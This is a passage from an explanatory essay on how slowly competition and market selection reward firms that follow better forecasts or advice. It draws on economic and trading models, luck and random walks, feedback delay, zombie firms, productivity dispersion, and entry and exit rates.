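LeBaron then made returns slightly predictable and gave traders different forecasting rules. All the traders valued money in the way that makes maximising growth the right aim, so the market should have favoured the best forecast, and eventually it did. In a comparison of nine rules, traders using the best one held 16 percent of the wealth after 20 years, compared with 11 percent under an equal split. If each rule's traders started with the same amount of money, the leaders' wealth grew about 2 percent a year faster than that of the other eight groups combined, the same gap as Arden's over Brook.

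Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, reached a similar conclusion using a model in which prices respond to trading. If all investors had the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs could not survive in the long run, but Yan called the process "excessively slow" at realistic parameter values.

Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found much faster losses in a model economy with many assets instead of one. An investor who misjudged expected returns by 20 percent lost almost 95 percent of his wealth in about 25 years, which implies a growth gap of more than 10 percent a year.

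Part of the explanation is probably that errors add up across separate bets. In the ticket market, suppose traders could bet on ten unrelated events each round, and the trader who doesn't defer wrongly believed they were all 50:50. The growth gap would be ten times as large, and he would fall to 10 percent of the wealth in 11 rounds instead of 109. A firm's decisions are not exactly like these bets, but an adviser that improves pricing, hiring, stock and maintenance should open a wider gap than one that improves only stock.

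Slow selection may never finish if traders come and go. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new traders keep entering the market, and better-informed traders die before their accuracy makes them rich. Prices depend mostly on people who became wealthy by being right in the past.

### Traders who are still learning

The trader who deferred in the ticket market knew from the first round which odds to use. A real firm has to find out whether an adviser is any good, and its rivals gain ground in the meantime. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, calculated how much ground a firm loses this way using regret, a measure from computer science.

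In their model, a trader's regret is the logarithm of the wealth he would have had by always using the best fixed division of stakes, chosen with hindsight, minus the logarithm of his actual wealth. Even a trader who knows the true odds has some regret, because outcomes rarely match the odds exactly. With two possible outcomes, his regret averages about 0.5, however long the market runs. If two traders start with equal wealth, the difference between their regrets at any time is the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth.

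A trader therefore survives only if his regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount, however well he does by an absolute standard. If he starts with no idea of the odds in a two-outcome market and learns them from results, his regret grows very slowly and his average loss per round falls towards zero. But the ratio of a rival's wealth to his still grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds if the rival knew the odds from the start, so a hundred times as many rounds makes the ratio about ten times as large.

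A trader can avoid this fate by starting with a short list of possible odds that includes the true ones. He gives each a probability and updates it after every result with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. If he starts with three equally likely candidates and the same wealth as a fully informed rival, his wealth never falls below a third of the rival's, whatever the results.

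A bettor whose list of candidate odds omits the true ones settles on the nearest candidate and eventually loses everything to a rival who learns the truth. How long he lasts depends on his error, ε, and on how quickly the rival learns. Against a rival who already knows the odds, his expected share of the wealth takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds to fall below half. Against rivals who learn more slowly, the limit is on the order of 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴, depending on how fast their regret grows. Leaving constants aside, an error of 10 percentage points gives limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds. An error of one point gives limits of 10,000, a million and 100 million.

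Easley and colleagues simulated a trader who settled on odds of 80:20 when the true odds were 70:30. His rival learned by trial and error which odds to use, from options that included the true ones. Over the first 10,000 rounds, the mistaken trader held at least half the wealth about half the time. By the second half of a million-round run, the rival held almost all of it. A purchasing director whose judgement is slightly worse than the best forecast could likewise keep her firm's position for a long time while rivals work out which forecast to trust.

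A change in the market can ruin a trader who learned the old conditions well. Suppose the true odds are 60:40 for 1,000 rounds and then switch to 40:60. A Bayesian trader who considers only these two possibilities is almost certain of 60:40 by the time of the switch. New results shift his beliefs no faster than the old ones did, so he needs about another 1,000 rounds before he considers the new odds as likely as the old ones. By then, a rival who noticed the switch at once would have taken practically all his wealth.

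Easley and colleagues propose adding a small amount to the probability of every possibility after each round, so that none is effectively ruled out. With their formula, the trader in this example would need about 170 rounds to recover instead of 1,000. They also suggest that a trader who may have left the truth off his list follow his own model but keep a record of how a more flexible method would have done. He switches to that method permanently once his own model has fallen further behind than bad luck could plausibly explain. A firm could test its managers' judgement against an adviser's in the same way.

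These results depend on gains that compound. Easley and colleagues note that economists studying auctions and online retail often treat each period's profit as separate from the next, and that under this assumption a slower learner can keep earning money without risk to its survival. If firms reinvest their profits, better learning can again lead to faster growth.

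## Luck and delay in the results that competition judges

Arden, the wholesaler that follows its forecast, grows on average 2 percentage points a year faster than Brook, but a warehouse fire or a lost contract can easily outweigh that advantage in any one year. Alchian used Borel's coin-tossing game to show that luck could even keep a firm in business for a century.

In an example Alchian gives, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second, eight hours a day. One player in each pair takes the lead on the first toss, and the pair stops when the other draws level. Half the pairs finish after two tosses. Yet Alchian says about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if players left their games to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand. The usual approximation, in which the chance that a game is still going after N tosses is about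 0.8/√N, gives slightly lower figures of about 80 games after ten years and 8 after a thousand.

The players in this game have no skill and the coins are fair, so the long games result only from the very large number of starts. Alchian concluded that we can't infer anything about a firm's decisions from its survival for a hundred years until we know how many similar firms started out, and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. If each firm made one bet a year, equivalent to a single coin toss, 8 percent of them would still be in the lead after a century. He even suggested that there might be fewer old firms than chance alone would produce.

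Old firms also fail less often than young ones, which could be due to luck rather than learning. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a review of models that rely on random variation, describes a 1991 model by Daniel Levinthal in which firms learn nothing. Each firm starts with some capital, which then rises and falls at random, and the firm closes when its capital hits a lower limit. Few firms fail at first, because it takes time to lose the starting capital. The failure rate then climbs, and later it falls because most of the firms still open have been lucky and have capital far above the limit.

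### How often the better-advised firm is ahead

Suppose the yearly gap between Arden's growth and Brook's averages 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10, which means the gap would lie between −8 and +12 points in about two years out of three. Luck changes the gap only when it affects the two firms differently. A wet summer that lowers both firms' growth equally leaves the gap unchanged.

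Over n years, Arden's advantage adds up to 2n points on average. Luck adds up more slowly, because good and bad years partly cancel, and its standard deviation after n years is 10√n. If the years are independent and the gap follows a bell curve, the probability that the better-advised firm has grown more after n years is

Φ(√n × mean gap / standard deviation of the gap)

Φ(x) is the probability that a quantity following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. For Arden, the probability is 58 percent after one year, 74 percent after ten and 84 percent after 25. It reaches 95 percent only after about 68 years.

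| Mean gap (standard deviation 10) | Ahead after 1 year | After 10 years | After 25 years | Years to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 54% | 62% | 69% | 271 |
| 2 points | 58% | 74% | 84% | 68 |
| 5 points | 69% | 94% | 99% | 11 |
| 10 points | 84% | over 99% | over 99% | 3 |

Halving a difference in average results quadruples the time needed to distinguish it from luck. An adviser that improves results slightly can therefore be well worth paying for even if an owner could not detect the improvement in a working lifetime.

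With these figures, Brook has about an 8 percent chance of being ahead of Arden at the end of every one of the first ten years, which would make it look like the better firm throughout.

The example probably does not exaggerate the noise. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* reports that, in studies of firm growth, systematic factors account for only a small part of the variation in growth rates between firms.

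Luck can also make advice look better than it is. Suppose a wholesaler earns £3 million in an average year, loses £1 million in an unlucky one, and then starts following a forecast worth £1 million a year. Its expected profit for the next year is £4 million. If it earns that, the owner sees a £5 million improvement and credits the forecast, though £4 million of it would have come anyway with the return to an average year.

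### A hundred pairs of firms

If there were 100 pairs like Arden and Brook in separate towns, each with its own luck, the average gap after one year would still have a mean of 2 points. Its standard deviation would be only 1, because averaging 100 independent results divides the standard deviation by √100. The probability that the firms following the forecast are ahead on average would be Φ(2), or about 98 percent.

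In that same year, the firm that ignores the forecast will be ahead in about 42 of the 100 towns, and its owner in each of those towns can produce honest accounts that seem to show the forecast is useless. Competition can still favour forecasting, because more money goes to the firms that use it across all the towns. Selection can therefore work on a large population even when nobody can tell who decided better in any single town.

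This only works if the pairs' luck is independent, but firms that follow the same forecast share its mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the variance in the gap comes from luck that hits all the pairs alike, such as a year in which the forecast misjudges the fashion in garden chairs. The deferring group's probability of being ahead after one year then drops from 98 percent to 73 percent, and even a million pairs would raise it only to 74 percent. Likewise, thousands of firms that take their advice from one AI model would provide far fewer independent tests of that advice than there are firms.

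### When there are few actors

When there are few firms or governments, chance can eliminate a better way of making decisions. Population geneticists call this effect random drift, and in 1962 Motoo Kimura calculated the probability that a new gene will spread through a whole population despite drift.

In a simple version of the model, there are always N actors. In each generation newcomers replace all of them, and each newcomer inherits its way of deciding from a randomly drawn member of the old generation. Deferring actors are slightly more likely to be drawn, by a fraction s. Sooner or later everyone decides the same way. If the population starts with one deferring actor, the probability that everyone ends up deferring is about

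(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

If one of 200 actors defers to better advice and gains a 1 percent advantage, its method has about a 2 percent chance of taking over. With no advantage, the chance would be 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent, so the advantage makes a takeover about four times as likely. But the better method still disappears about 98 percent of the time. More than a third of the time, it disappears in the first generation because the only deferring actor leaves no successor.

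The odds that deferring actors take over depend heavily on how many there are at the start. Ten out of 200 would take over about 18 percent of the time, and 50 would do so about 64 percent of the time. Population size also matters. Among only 20 actors, a single deferring one takes over 6 percent of the time with the 1 percent advantage and 5 percent without it, so the outcome is mostly chance. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs any advantage much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of actors.

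Firms differ from genes in ways that change these numbers, mostly in favour of the better method. A gene that dies out can return only by a fresh mutation, whereas a forecasting company that loses its one customer can look for another. If it started again with one customer 35 times, each time after losing the last, its method would have about a 50% chance of taking over at least once. Firms can also adapt by deliberately copying a rival's method, which can be much faster than inheritance. In the model, a takeover would take hundreds of generations, and a generation of firms may last decades.

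Other differences can make selection weaker in practice than in the model. The model's 1 percent is an advantage in leaving successors, but a firm with 1 percent more profit may leave none, since most firms do not found others. The formula also keeps the advantage constant, although a forecast can become less useful as more rivals act on it. And it counts every actor equally, so it cannot represent one giant firm whose refusal to defer outweighs the choices of a hundred small ones.

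### Luck that lasts

Some luck lasts only a year, as when a dry summer helps a seller of garden furniture. Other kinds of luck accumulate. A customer won by accident may stay for decades, and a lucky choice of machine keeps costs low until the machine wears out. Economists model this accumulation with a random walk, a quantity that starts each period where it ended the last one and then moves up or down at random.

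In *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2004), Denrell showed that long, unbroken leads between two equally good competitors are much more likely than most people think, because people expect the two to take turns in the lead. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* gives the example of a symmetric random walk that starts at zero and runs for ten periods. It is most likely to spend all ten above zero or all ten below, and least likely to split them evenly.

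Winkler (2023) presents the same problem as a race in which two runners repeatedly draw the distance they advance from the same distribution, and one of them wins a prize only if he leads after every step. For ten steps, a classical theorem puts his chance at 17.6 percent. The chance that either runner leads from start to finish is therefore 35 percent, compared with a 6 percent chance that each leads after exactly five steps. Over 20 steps, the chance that one runner leads throughout is still 25 percent. Leads last because a runner who is ahead after one step is as likely to extend the lead as to lose ground, and he can lose a little ground and still be ahead.

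Denrell then asked whether luck of this kind could produce the lasting differences in profit that business researchers usually attribute to superior firms. He used the standard Cournot model of competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. Firms' costs followed random walks, and their profits persisted substantially.

A little luck can make one firm much more profitable than its rival. In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, and the price in pounds is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If both have costs of £40 a unit, each earns £400. If chance moves one firm's costs to £38 and the other's to £42, the first earns £484 and the second £324. The lucky firm earns about 50% more than its rival, and because costs follow a random walk, it is likely to keep earning more for years.

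Denrell concluded that persistent profits are not necessarily strong evidence that a firm was different from the start. His result does not show that luck explains any particular firm's success, because an industry in which good advice mattered could produce the same persistent profits.

Early luck can also make later success more likely. Suppose two wholesalers start with one customer each, and each new customer picks a wholesaler with probability equal to its current share of customers, perhaps because people ask their neighbours. The shares eventually settle, but the first wholesaler's final share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100 percent. Wernerfelt (2022) reaches a similar result for firms that plan ahead. In his model, two identical firms invest in a series of assets that are worth more together than apart, and each investment succeeds after a random wait. The firm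 whose first investments succeed early has more to gain from the next one, so the two firms become increasingly different.

The long leads make it hard to say when a record is too good to be luck. The economist John Sutton proposed a benchmark, which Lien (2006) explains in *How Long Is Long, and How Short Is Short?* Researchers use the leader's initial advantage in market share and how much shares in that industry usually fluctuate to calculate how long its lead would last if shares followed a random walk. A lead that lasts much longer suggests that something besides luck sustains it. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, studied American firms from 1965 to 2008. A plain random walk did not fit the persistence of performance very well, but the fit improved when they let firms differ in how often their resources changed, without assuming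 that any firm was better than another on average.

### Waiting for results

In the formula for how often the better-advised firm is ahead, n is the number of independent results, and a year may bring many of them or none. Feedback delay, the time between a decision and the result that lets people judge it, postpones the first result and usually reduces how many results a manager or firm ever sees.

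A firm can quickly learn whether it priced a garden table well, but it can take twenty years to learn whether a research programme or a railway was a good idea. Suppose the better advice in each case has the same advantage per decision as Arden's has per year, a mean gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 10.

| Decision | Results after 40 years | Chance the better advice is ahead by then | Wait for 95% |
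|---|---|---|---|
| Price, reset every week | 2,080 | over 99.9% | 16 months |
| Twenty-year project, one started each year | 21 | 82% | 87 years |
| Twenty-year project, one at a time | 2 | 61% | 1,360 years |

In practice, weekly prices are not fully independent tests, since one cold month affects four of them, and a single large project may matter far more than one price. Still, the wholesaler could learn from its own sales within a couple of years whether to trust a pricing adviser. But a railway planner will probably retire after seeing one or two results, and voters will judge the government on other things long before the trains run.

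A company could instead start 100 research projects at once and have a 98 percent chance of seeing a difference in year 20. But it would then be evaluating 20-year-old advice from people who may have left or software that its maker has long since replaced.

Early results can be misleading. Suppose a laboratory's advisers recommend a programme that costs £1 million a year for twenty years and then earns £5 million a year. An otherwise identical rival that ignores this advice will report £1 million more profit in each of those twenty years, so competition based on yearly profit will favour the rival throughout.

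Delay also weakens trial and error. Alchian thought trial and error could lead a firm to the best course only if no step made things worse and the firm could compare each result with what other actions would have produced. He thought the available evidence was overwhelmingly against both conditions.

When the environment changes, a firm cannot tell what a decision did by comparing its results before and after. If Brook raises its prices in March and sells less in April, it can attribute the drop to the higher prices only if nothing else affecting sales changed. That may be roughly true over a month, but it is never true over twenty years, and trial and error then, in Alchian's phrase, "becomes survival or death".

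### When competition eliminates firms too early

When firms learn slowly, their current results may be a poor guide to how good they will become, but competition can act only on current results. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated an industry to see how many promising firms competition would eliminate.

Each simulated firm made 20 yes-or-no choices, ten in one department, such as research, and ten in another, such as marketing. That allows about a million combinations. The payoff from each choice depended on about seven of the others, so a change that raised one payoff could lower others. Firms searched for better combinations by trying to change one choice at a time, twice per period. In each run, 200 firms started from random combinations and searched for 100 periods. The results are averages over 100 runs.

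Some firms failed at the end of each period. A firm's chance of surviving depended on its performance relative to the best firm's at that moment. Under weak selection about half the firms failed over the whole run, and under strong selection about 95 percent did.

Levinthal and Posen compared four ways of searching. When no firm could fail, all four eventually led to the same average performance. They counted a firm that survived to period 100 as a mistake if it did not belong among the best. If ten firms survived, for example, a mistake was any survivor outside the ten best of the original 200, including those that had failed. The last column gives the results under strong selection.

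| Strategy | How the firm searches | Survivors that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Makes a change, and reverses it if results get worse | 71% |
| Integrated | Tests each change beforehand and makes only those that improve the whole firm | 65% |
| Parallel | Each department tests its own changes, looking only at its own results | 66% |
| Sequential | As parallel, but the second department starts searching only in period 30 | 77% |

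Most of the survivors, then, were the wrong firms. But choosing survivors at random would have produced about 95 percent mistakes, so competition did considerably better than chance. Levinthal and Posen also note that weak selection makes fewer mistakes, and suggest that gentler competition may be better for society. That inference looks shaky, because weak selection did no better than strong selection when each is compared with chance. With the baseline strategy, 41 of the 102 survivors of weak selection were mistakes, but random choice would have produced only about 50, since a randomly chosen firm is much more likely to be in the top half than in the top twentieth.

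Early results predicted later performance better for some strategies than for others. The correlation between performance in period 15 and performance in period 100 was 0.52 for integrated firms, 0.36 for baseline firms and 0.27 for sequential firms. Sequential firms did very well at first, but much of what they had learned in the first department became obsolete once the second began to change.

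In another experiment, the firms faced a single round of elimination in period 15, much as a start-up might face one decision by a venture capital investor. Error rates rose for every strategy. Judging firms on the previous 20 periods of results, instead of only the latest, raised the error rate for three of the four strategies. A long record helps when a firm stays the same, as Arden and Brook do, but if a firm has been steadily improving, its old results mostly reflect how it performed before it improved.

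Levinthal and Posen then had firms with different strategies compete. When half the firms were baseline and half integrated, integrated firms made up 63 percent of the survivors of strong selection, and one of them was the best survivor nearly 80 percent of the time. Sequential firms lost to baseline firms in the same contest. Integrated firms had steadier results along the way, so selection was less error-prone for them, though their eventual performance would have been no better.

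A good adviser lets a firm test changes before making them, which suggests that following one could help the firm survive by making its results steadier as well as better. Advice that takes a long time to help may have the opposite effect. A firm that follows it could look like a sequential firm after period 30, with its old habits obsolete and its new ones still unfinished.

These effects were larger for individual firms than for the industry. After strong selection, surviving integrated firms outperformed surviving baseline firms by an average of only 0.0047, on a scale where the typical firm reached 0.69. The simulated market also never changed, and no new firms entered it, so nobody could take up the promising ideas of a firm that had failed too soon.

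## Slack, exit and entry among firms

Levinthal and Posen decided in advance how many of their simulated firms would fail, and they allowed no new firms to enter. In a real industry, the number of failures depends on how much slack firms have, and newcomers replace many of the firms that fail.

### What gives a firm slack

A firm has more slack if its customers cannot easily switch. Concrete plants are a good example because they all make much the same product, which is expensive to move. Suppose it costs 50p to haul a cubic metre of concrete one mile. If the nearest rival is 20 miles away, a plant can charge the builder next door almost £10 per cubic metre more than the rival charges at its own gate, and can waste most of that on bad decisions. If the rival is 4 miles away, the plant can charge less than £2 more.

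In *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of why some businesses get more output than others from the same inputs, Syverson (2010) describes his own study of American concrete plants. In areas with more construction, and so more plants close together, the least productive plants were more productive, average productivity was higher, and productivity varied less between plants. Builders buy almost all the concrete but spend little of their budgets on it, so productive plants are unlikely to have caused the extra construction. This pattern would appear if the least productive plants closed, but also if plants improved under competitive pressure.

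Thin margins reduce slack because even a small mistake can cause a loss. Brook, the wholesaler that overrules its forecast, loses 1 percent of sales by doing so. If well-run firms in its trade keep 4 percent of sales as profit, Brook could make four mistakes of that size and still break even. If they keep half a percent, one such mistake would cause a loss.

Slack also depends on how low a return the owners will accept. Brook earns 12 percent a year on its capital. An investment fund that wanted 15 percent would sell the firm or replace the purchasing director, while a family that enjoys running it might accept 5 percent for decades.

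In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored the management practices of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son. Better-managed firms were more productive and more likely to survive, but the sample still included a long tail of very badly managed firms.

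### When a better-informed rival arrives

*Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (Leoni, 2008) models a monopolist that must buy its materials one period ahead, before it knows demand and costs. Each contract delivers materials only if a particular outcome occurs, so the monopolist orders most for the outcomes it thinks likely. Less accurate beliefs lower its long-run profit, but the profit stays above zero unless the beliefs are wildly wrong.

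Leoni then let other firms enter at the start and compete with the monopolist by choosing how much to produce. He concluded that if even one entrant predicts accurately and the monopolist does not, the monopolist's profit eventually falls to zero. The monopolist orders too little for the situations that actually arise, and its rival supplies the customers instead.

This conclusion probably goes too far. In Leoni's proof, a firm's order depends on the probability it gave to the entire history of outcomes. If the firm keeps misjudging the odds, that probability becomes vanishingly small compared with the true one, and its orders shrink with it. But a firm that buys one period ahead should care only about the odds for the next period. Its orders would then be wrong by a similar amount each time, and it could earn a reduced profit indefinitely.

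Fixed costs can turn a reduced profit into a loss. Suppose a product's price in pounds is 100 minus the number of units sold, and every seller has fixed costs of £200. A firm that follows good advice can make each unit for £40, but the established firm ignores the advice and spends £50. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given the other's output.

| Firms in the market | Established firm's profit | Newcomer's profit |
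|---|---|---|
| Established firm alone | £425 | none |
| Established firm and a newcomer that also ignores the advice | £78 | £78 |
| Established firm and a newcomer that follows the advice | −£22 | £344 |

The badly advised established firm survives if it has no rival or if its rival is just as badly advised. It makes a loss only when its rival is better advised, so anything that keeps such a rival out protects bad decisions. A newcomer will stay out if a licence, a network of shops or a new factory costs more than it can expect to earn after entering.

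The established firm might also respond to a new rival by changing how it works. Syverson describes a study by James Schmitz of American iron ore mines, which the cost of shipping ore had long protected from foreign competition. For decades they produced about two tons of ore per hour worked. Around 1980, Brazilian ore became as cheap as local ore in the Great Lakes region. The mines negotiated looser limits on the tasks managers could assign to each worker, and by 1985 they were producing four tons an hour. The gain came from existing mines adapting rather than from less productive mines closing, and they stayed competitive even as the price of Brazilian ore kept falling.

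Schmitz, Thomas Holmes and David Levine have also explained why a protected firm may put off a profitable change. Adopting a new method usually disrupts production for a while, and lost sales cost more when each sale is more profitable. Suppose a wholesaler would lose £5 million of sales while its staff learned to order by a forecast. It would lose £1 million of profit if its margin were 20 percent, but only £150,000 if its margin were 3 percent. A protected firm, with its higher margins, therefore has less incentive to change as well as less need to.

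Xavier Vives has shown that more competition in a market of fixed size can reduce firms' incentive to invest in better methods. One reason is that a firm with fewer customers has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. If a good adviser charged every firm the same large fee, an industry of many small firms might be slower to hire the adviser than an industry of a few large ones.

### Lenders who keep failing firms open

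A firm can survive for years without making a profit if a lender covers its losses. Suppose Brook is in a price war with Arden, the wholesaler that follows the forecast, and is losing £500,000 a year. Brook owes a bank £10 million at 7 percent interest. If the bank cuts the rate to 2 percent, Brook saves £500,000 a year, which offsets its loss and lets it stay open.

The bank may have good reason to do this. If Brook closed and its assets fetched only £6 million, the bank would have to report a £4 million loss at once. A bank that is short of capital may prefer to give up £500,000 a year and hope that things improve. Governments can do the same more openly with subsidies, guarantees or tariffs.

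Economists call borrowers that survive in this way zombie firms. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap argued in 2008 that large Japanese banks had kept many insolvent borrowers going after Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s. These firms held on to workers and customers, which lowered healthy firms' profits and discouraged new firms from entering. Lenient lending can therefore let bad decisions persist, both by keeping the firms that make them in business and by keeping out firms that might replace them.

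Selection may even have favoured inefficient firms in Japan for a time. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (Klein, 2007) compares two studies of the period. Nishimura, Nakajima and Kiyota followed Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998 and found that during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997, efficient firms closed while inefficient ones survived, mainly among recent entrants. Okada and Horioka replied that selection was still working but that unusual bank behaviour had changed its direction, so that the most and the least efficient firms survived and those in the middle closed.

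Neither study shows that the efficient firms that exited had failed in the ordinary sense. Klein agreed with a reader that owners may close a good business because its assets are worth more elsewhere, while a weak firm stays open because its assets have no better use. If so, counting closures can make an industry's best firms look like failures. The crisis was also short, and banks cannot support loss-making borrowers forever.

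### How well competition sorts the survivors

Economists often measure how well a business runs by its total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted total of the labour, capital and materials used. Productivity varies widely within industries, which would not happen if competition quickly removed weak businesses. Syverson found that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same inputs. In China and India the average ratio is over 5.

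Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much such differences lower productivity. They calculated how much an extra worker or unit of capital would add at each plant. In an efficient industry these amounts would be about the same everywhere, because workers and capital would move to the plants where they added most. The gaps were much larger in China and India than in the United States. Shrinking them to the American level would raise manufacturing productivity by an estimated 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. Cheap loans to favoured firms are one possible cause of these gaps, though errors in the data and the cost of moving equipment would also create some.

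The productivity spread between plants has not narrowed in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) cover 86 manufacturing industries and compare the plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity in each. In the average industry, the more productive plant made about 59 percent more from the same inputs in 1987 and about 70 percent more in 2021. When larger plants are given more weight, the increase is smaller, from 58 percent to 63 percent.

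A wide spread in productivity does not prove that selection is weak, because new differences may appear as fast as competition removes old ones. Productivity leads fade quickly. According to the studies Syverson reviews, a plant that is 10 percent more productive than its industry's average this year is typically only 6 to 8 percent above it next year. At the middle of that range, about half the lead disappears in two years. Measurement error makes leads appear to fade faster than they do, but selection still has less time to act on a lead that is partly temporary.

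More productive businesses are more likely to survive in almost every country and industry that economists have examined. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) found that, in large samples of French and Italian manufacturers, the more efficient firms earned higher profits year after year but hardly grew faster. Differences in productivity accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent of the variance in growth rates. Many industries may be full of firms like Arden and Brook, which both make money and leave each other alone.

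*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) extended the work to 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. A firm's growth depended more on whether its productivity had recently improved relative to its rivals' than on how high its productivity was, but the two together explained little of the differences in growth. The link was stronger among small and medium-sized firms. The data did not show whether firms with missing records had closed, so these results cover only growth.

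Selection could still be fast even if productivity explains only a small share of the variance in firm growth. In the French data, yearly growth rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If productivity accounts for 4 percent of the variance, its correlation with growth is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. A firm one standard deviation more productive than average would then grow 4 points a year faster, enough to transform an industry within a few decades if the lead lasted.

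But one standard deviation is a large difference in productivity, about 65 percent more value added per worker. If advice raised value added per worker by 5 percent, the same calculation gives a growth gap of only about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, the non-deferring firms' market share would take more than 500 years to fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. Even this may overstate the speed of the decline, because a firm whose sales jump will look more productive that year whether or not it made better decisions.

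Dosi and colleagues also divided each industry's productivity growth into growth from improvements inside firms and growth from workers shifting towards more productive firms. Improvements inside firms contributed more, so among firms that stayed in business, adaptation raised productivity more than selection did.

Selection may look weak partly because productivity is the wrong measure. Customers' money keeps a business open, and Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, showed that a more efficient business can have lower income. They studied industries in which they could see both the quantity each plant made and the price it charged. Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less. Most earlier research had measured output by revenue, which mixes efficiency with the ability to charge a high price.

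Suppose two plants each spend £105 on inputs. One makes 110 units and sells them for £1 each, for a profit of £5. The other makes 100 units, but its customers like its location and pay £1.20 each, so its profit is £15. The less efficient plant has three times the profit and is more likely to survive a bad year. Work by Foster and colleagues suggests that such differences in demand matter a great deal to survival, even among plants that make nearly identical products, so a firm that follows excellent advice on production may still lose to one with a better site.

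### Who replaces the firms that close

So far the question has been whether non-deferring firms close. The share that remains in the long run also depends on who opens.

Suppose E new firms open each year. A share p of them are deferring firms, and the rest are not. Each year a fraction h1 of deferring firms and a fraction h0 of non-deferring firms close. If there are D deferring firms, their number stops changing when closures equal openings:

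h1 × D = p × E

The number of deferring firms therefore settles at pE/h1, and by the same reasoning the number of non-deferring firms settles at (1 − p)E/h0. E cancels out, and the long-run share of deferring firms is

(p/h1) / (p/h1 + (1 − p)/h0)

If 6 percent of deferring firms and 9 percent of non-deferring firms close each year, a deferring firm lasts about 17 years on average and a non-deferring one about 11. If 30 percent of entrants defer, dividing each type's share of entrants by its closure rate gives a long-run deferring share of 5 / (5 + 7.8), or about 39 percent. Non-deferring firms still make up most of the industry, even though competition closes them at 1.5 times the rate of deferring firms.

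| Entrants that defer | Exit rates 9% and 9% | Exit rates 6% and 9% | Exit rates 6% and 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 39% | 56% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 96% |

In each pair of exit rates, the rate for deferring firms comes first. In the case where 39 percent of firms defer, doubling the exit rate of non-deferring firms raises that share to 56 percent. Doubling the share of entrants that defer, with the original exit rates, raises it from 39 to 69 percent. If 30 percent of entrants defer, deferring firms can reach 90 percent of the industry only if the others close 21 times as often. If no entrants defer, deferring firms eventually disappear, however rarely they close.

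Entry can also change an industry much faster than the growth gap usually does. Suppose every firm in an industry ignores the forecast, 9 percent close each year whether or not they follow it, and from now on every replacement follows it. After about seven and a half years, half the firms that ignore the forecast are gone, and after 24 years only a tenth remain, even though ignoring it did them no harm. Actual industries would take longer to finish changing, because old firms close less often than young ones.

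The formula counts firms regardless of size. Suppose all entrants start at the same size, deferring firms grow by 2 percent a year, and the others don't grow. Growth then offsets part of the sales lost through closures, so 4 percent replaces the deferring firms' 6 percent closure rate in the formula. Their share of sales settles at about 49 percent, compared with 39 percent of firms. If they grew by 6 percent a year, their share of sales would keep rising towards 100 percent, even though most entrants still ignored the advice.

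These calculations treat p as fixed, but it can change for many reasons. A founder who learned the trade at Brook will probably order as Brook does, while one with no experience has no judgement to defend and may welcome a forecast.

### Newcomers with opinions of their own

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) simulated a million people betting every week for 300 years to see what happens when traders come and go. Each bet is on a signal with two outcomes, such as whether an influential journalist writes an optimistic or a pessimistic article. The true probability of optimism is the average of the probabilities people assign to it. After each result, people move their beliefs slightly towards what happened, so they gradually forget anything more than about a year old.

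If nobody died, everyone would come to agree on the true probability. In the simulation, though, people live for another 50 years on average, and a newcomer with a random initial belief between 0 and 100 percent replaces each person who dies, so the disagreement never ends. Individual beliefs typically differ from the average by about 4 percentage points. The probability implied by market prices, which richer people influence most, is usually within 1 percent of the truth but sometimes off by more than 15 percent.

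Accurate beliefs take over in the earlier theorems, and Bouchaud and Farmer regard death and replacement as the essential reason they do not in this model. But nobody in the model has better information or a better method than anyone else. Some people happen to hold beliefs closer to the truth for a while and make money from them. The model therefore shows that accuracy cannot build up in a market when it comes by luck and dies with its owner, but it does not show that a group with a reliably better adviser would fail to gain ground.

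Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, reached almost the opposite conclusion with a model that also has a steady stream of random newcomers. One firm enters the industry in each period, whether or not there is any profit to make. It picks an output at random, never changes it, and closes if its accumulated profits fall below zero. If firms are tiny compared with the market and entry is cheap, the industry eventually consists almost entirely of firms that happen to produce at their most profitable output, even though no firm plans or learns.

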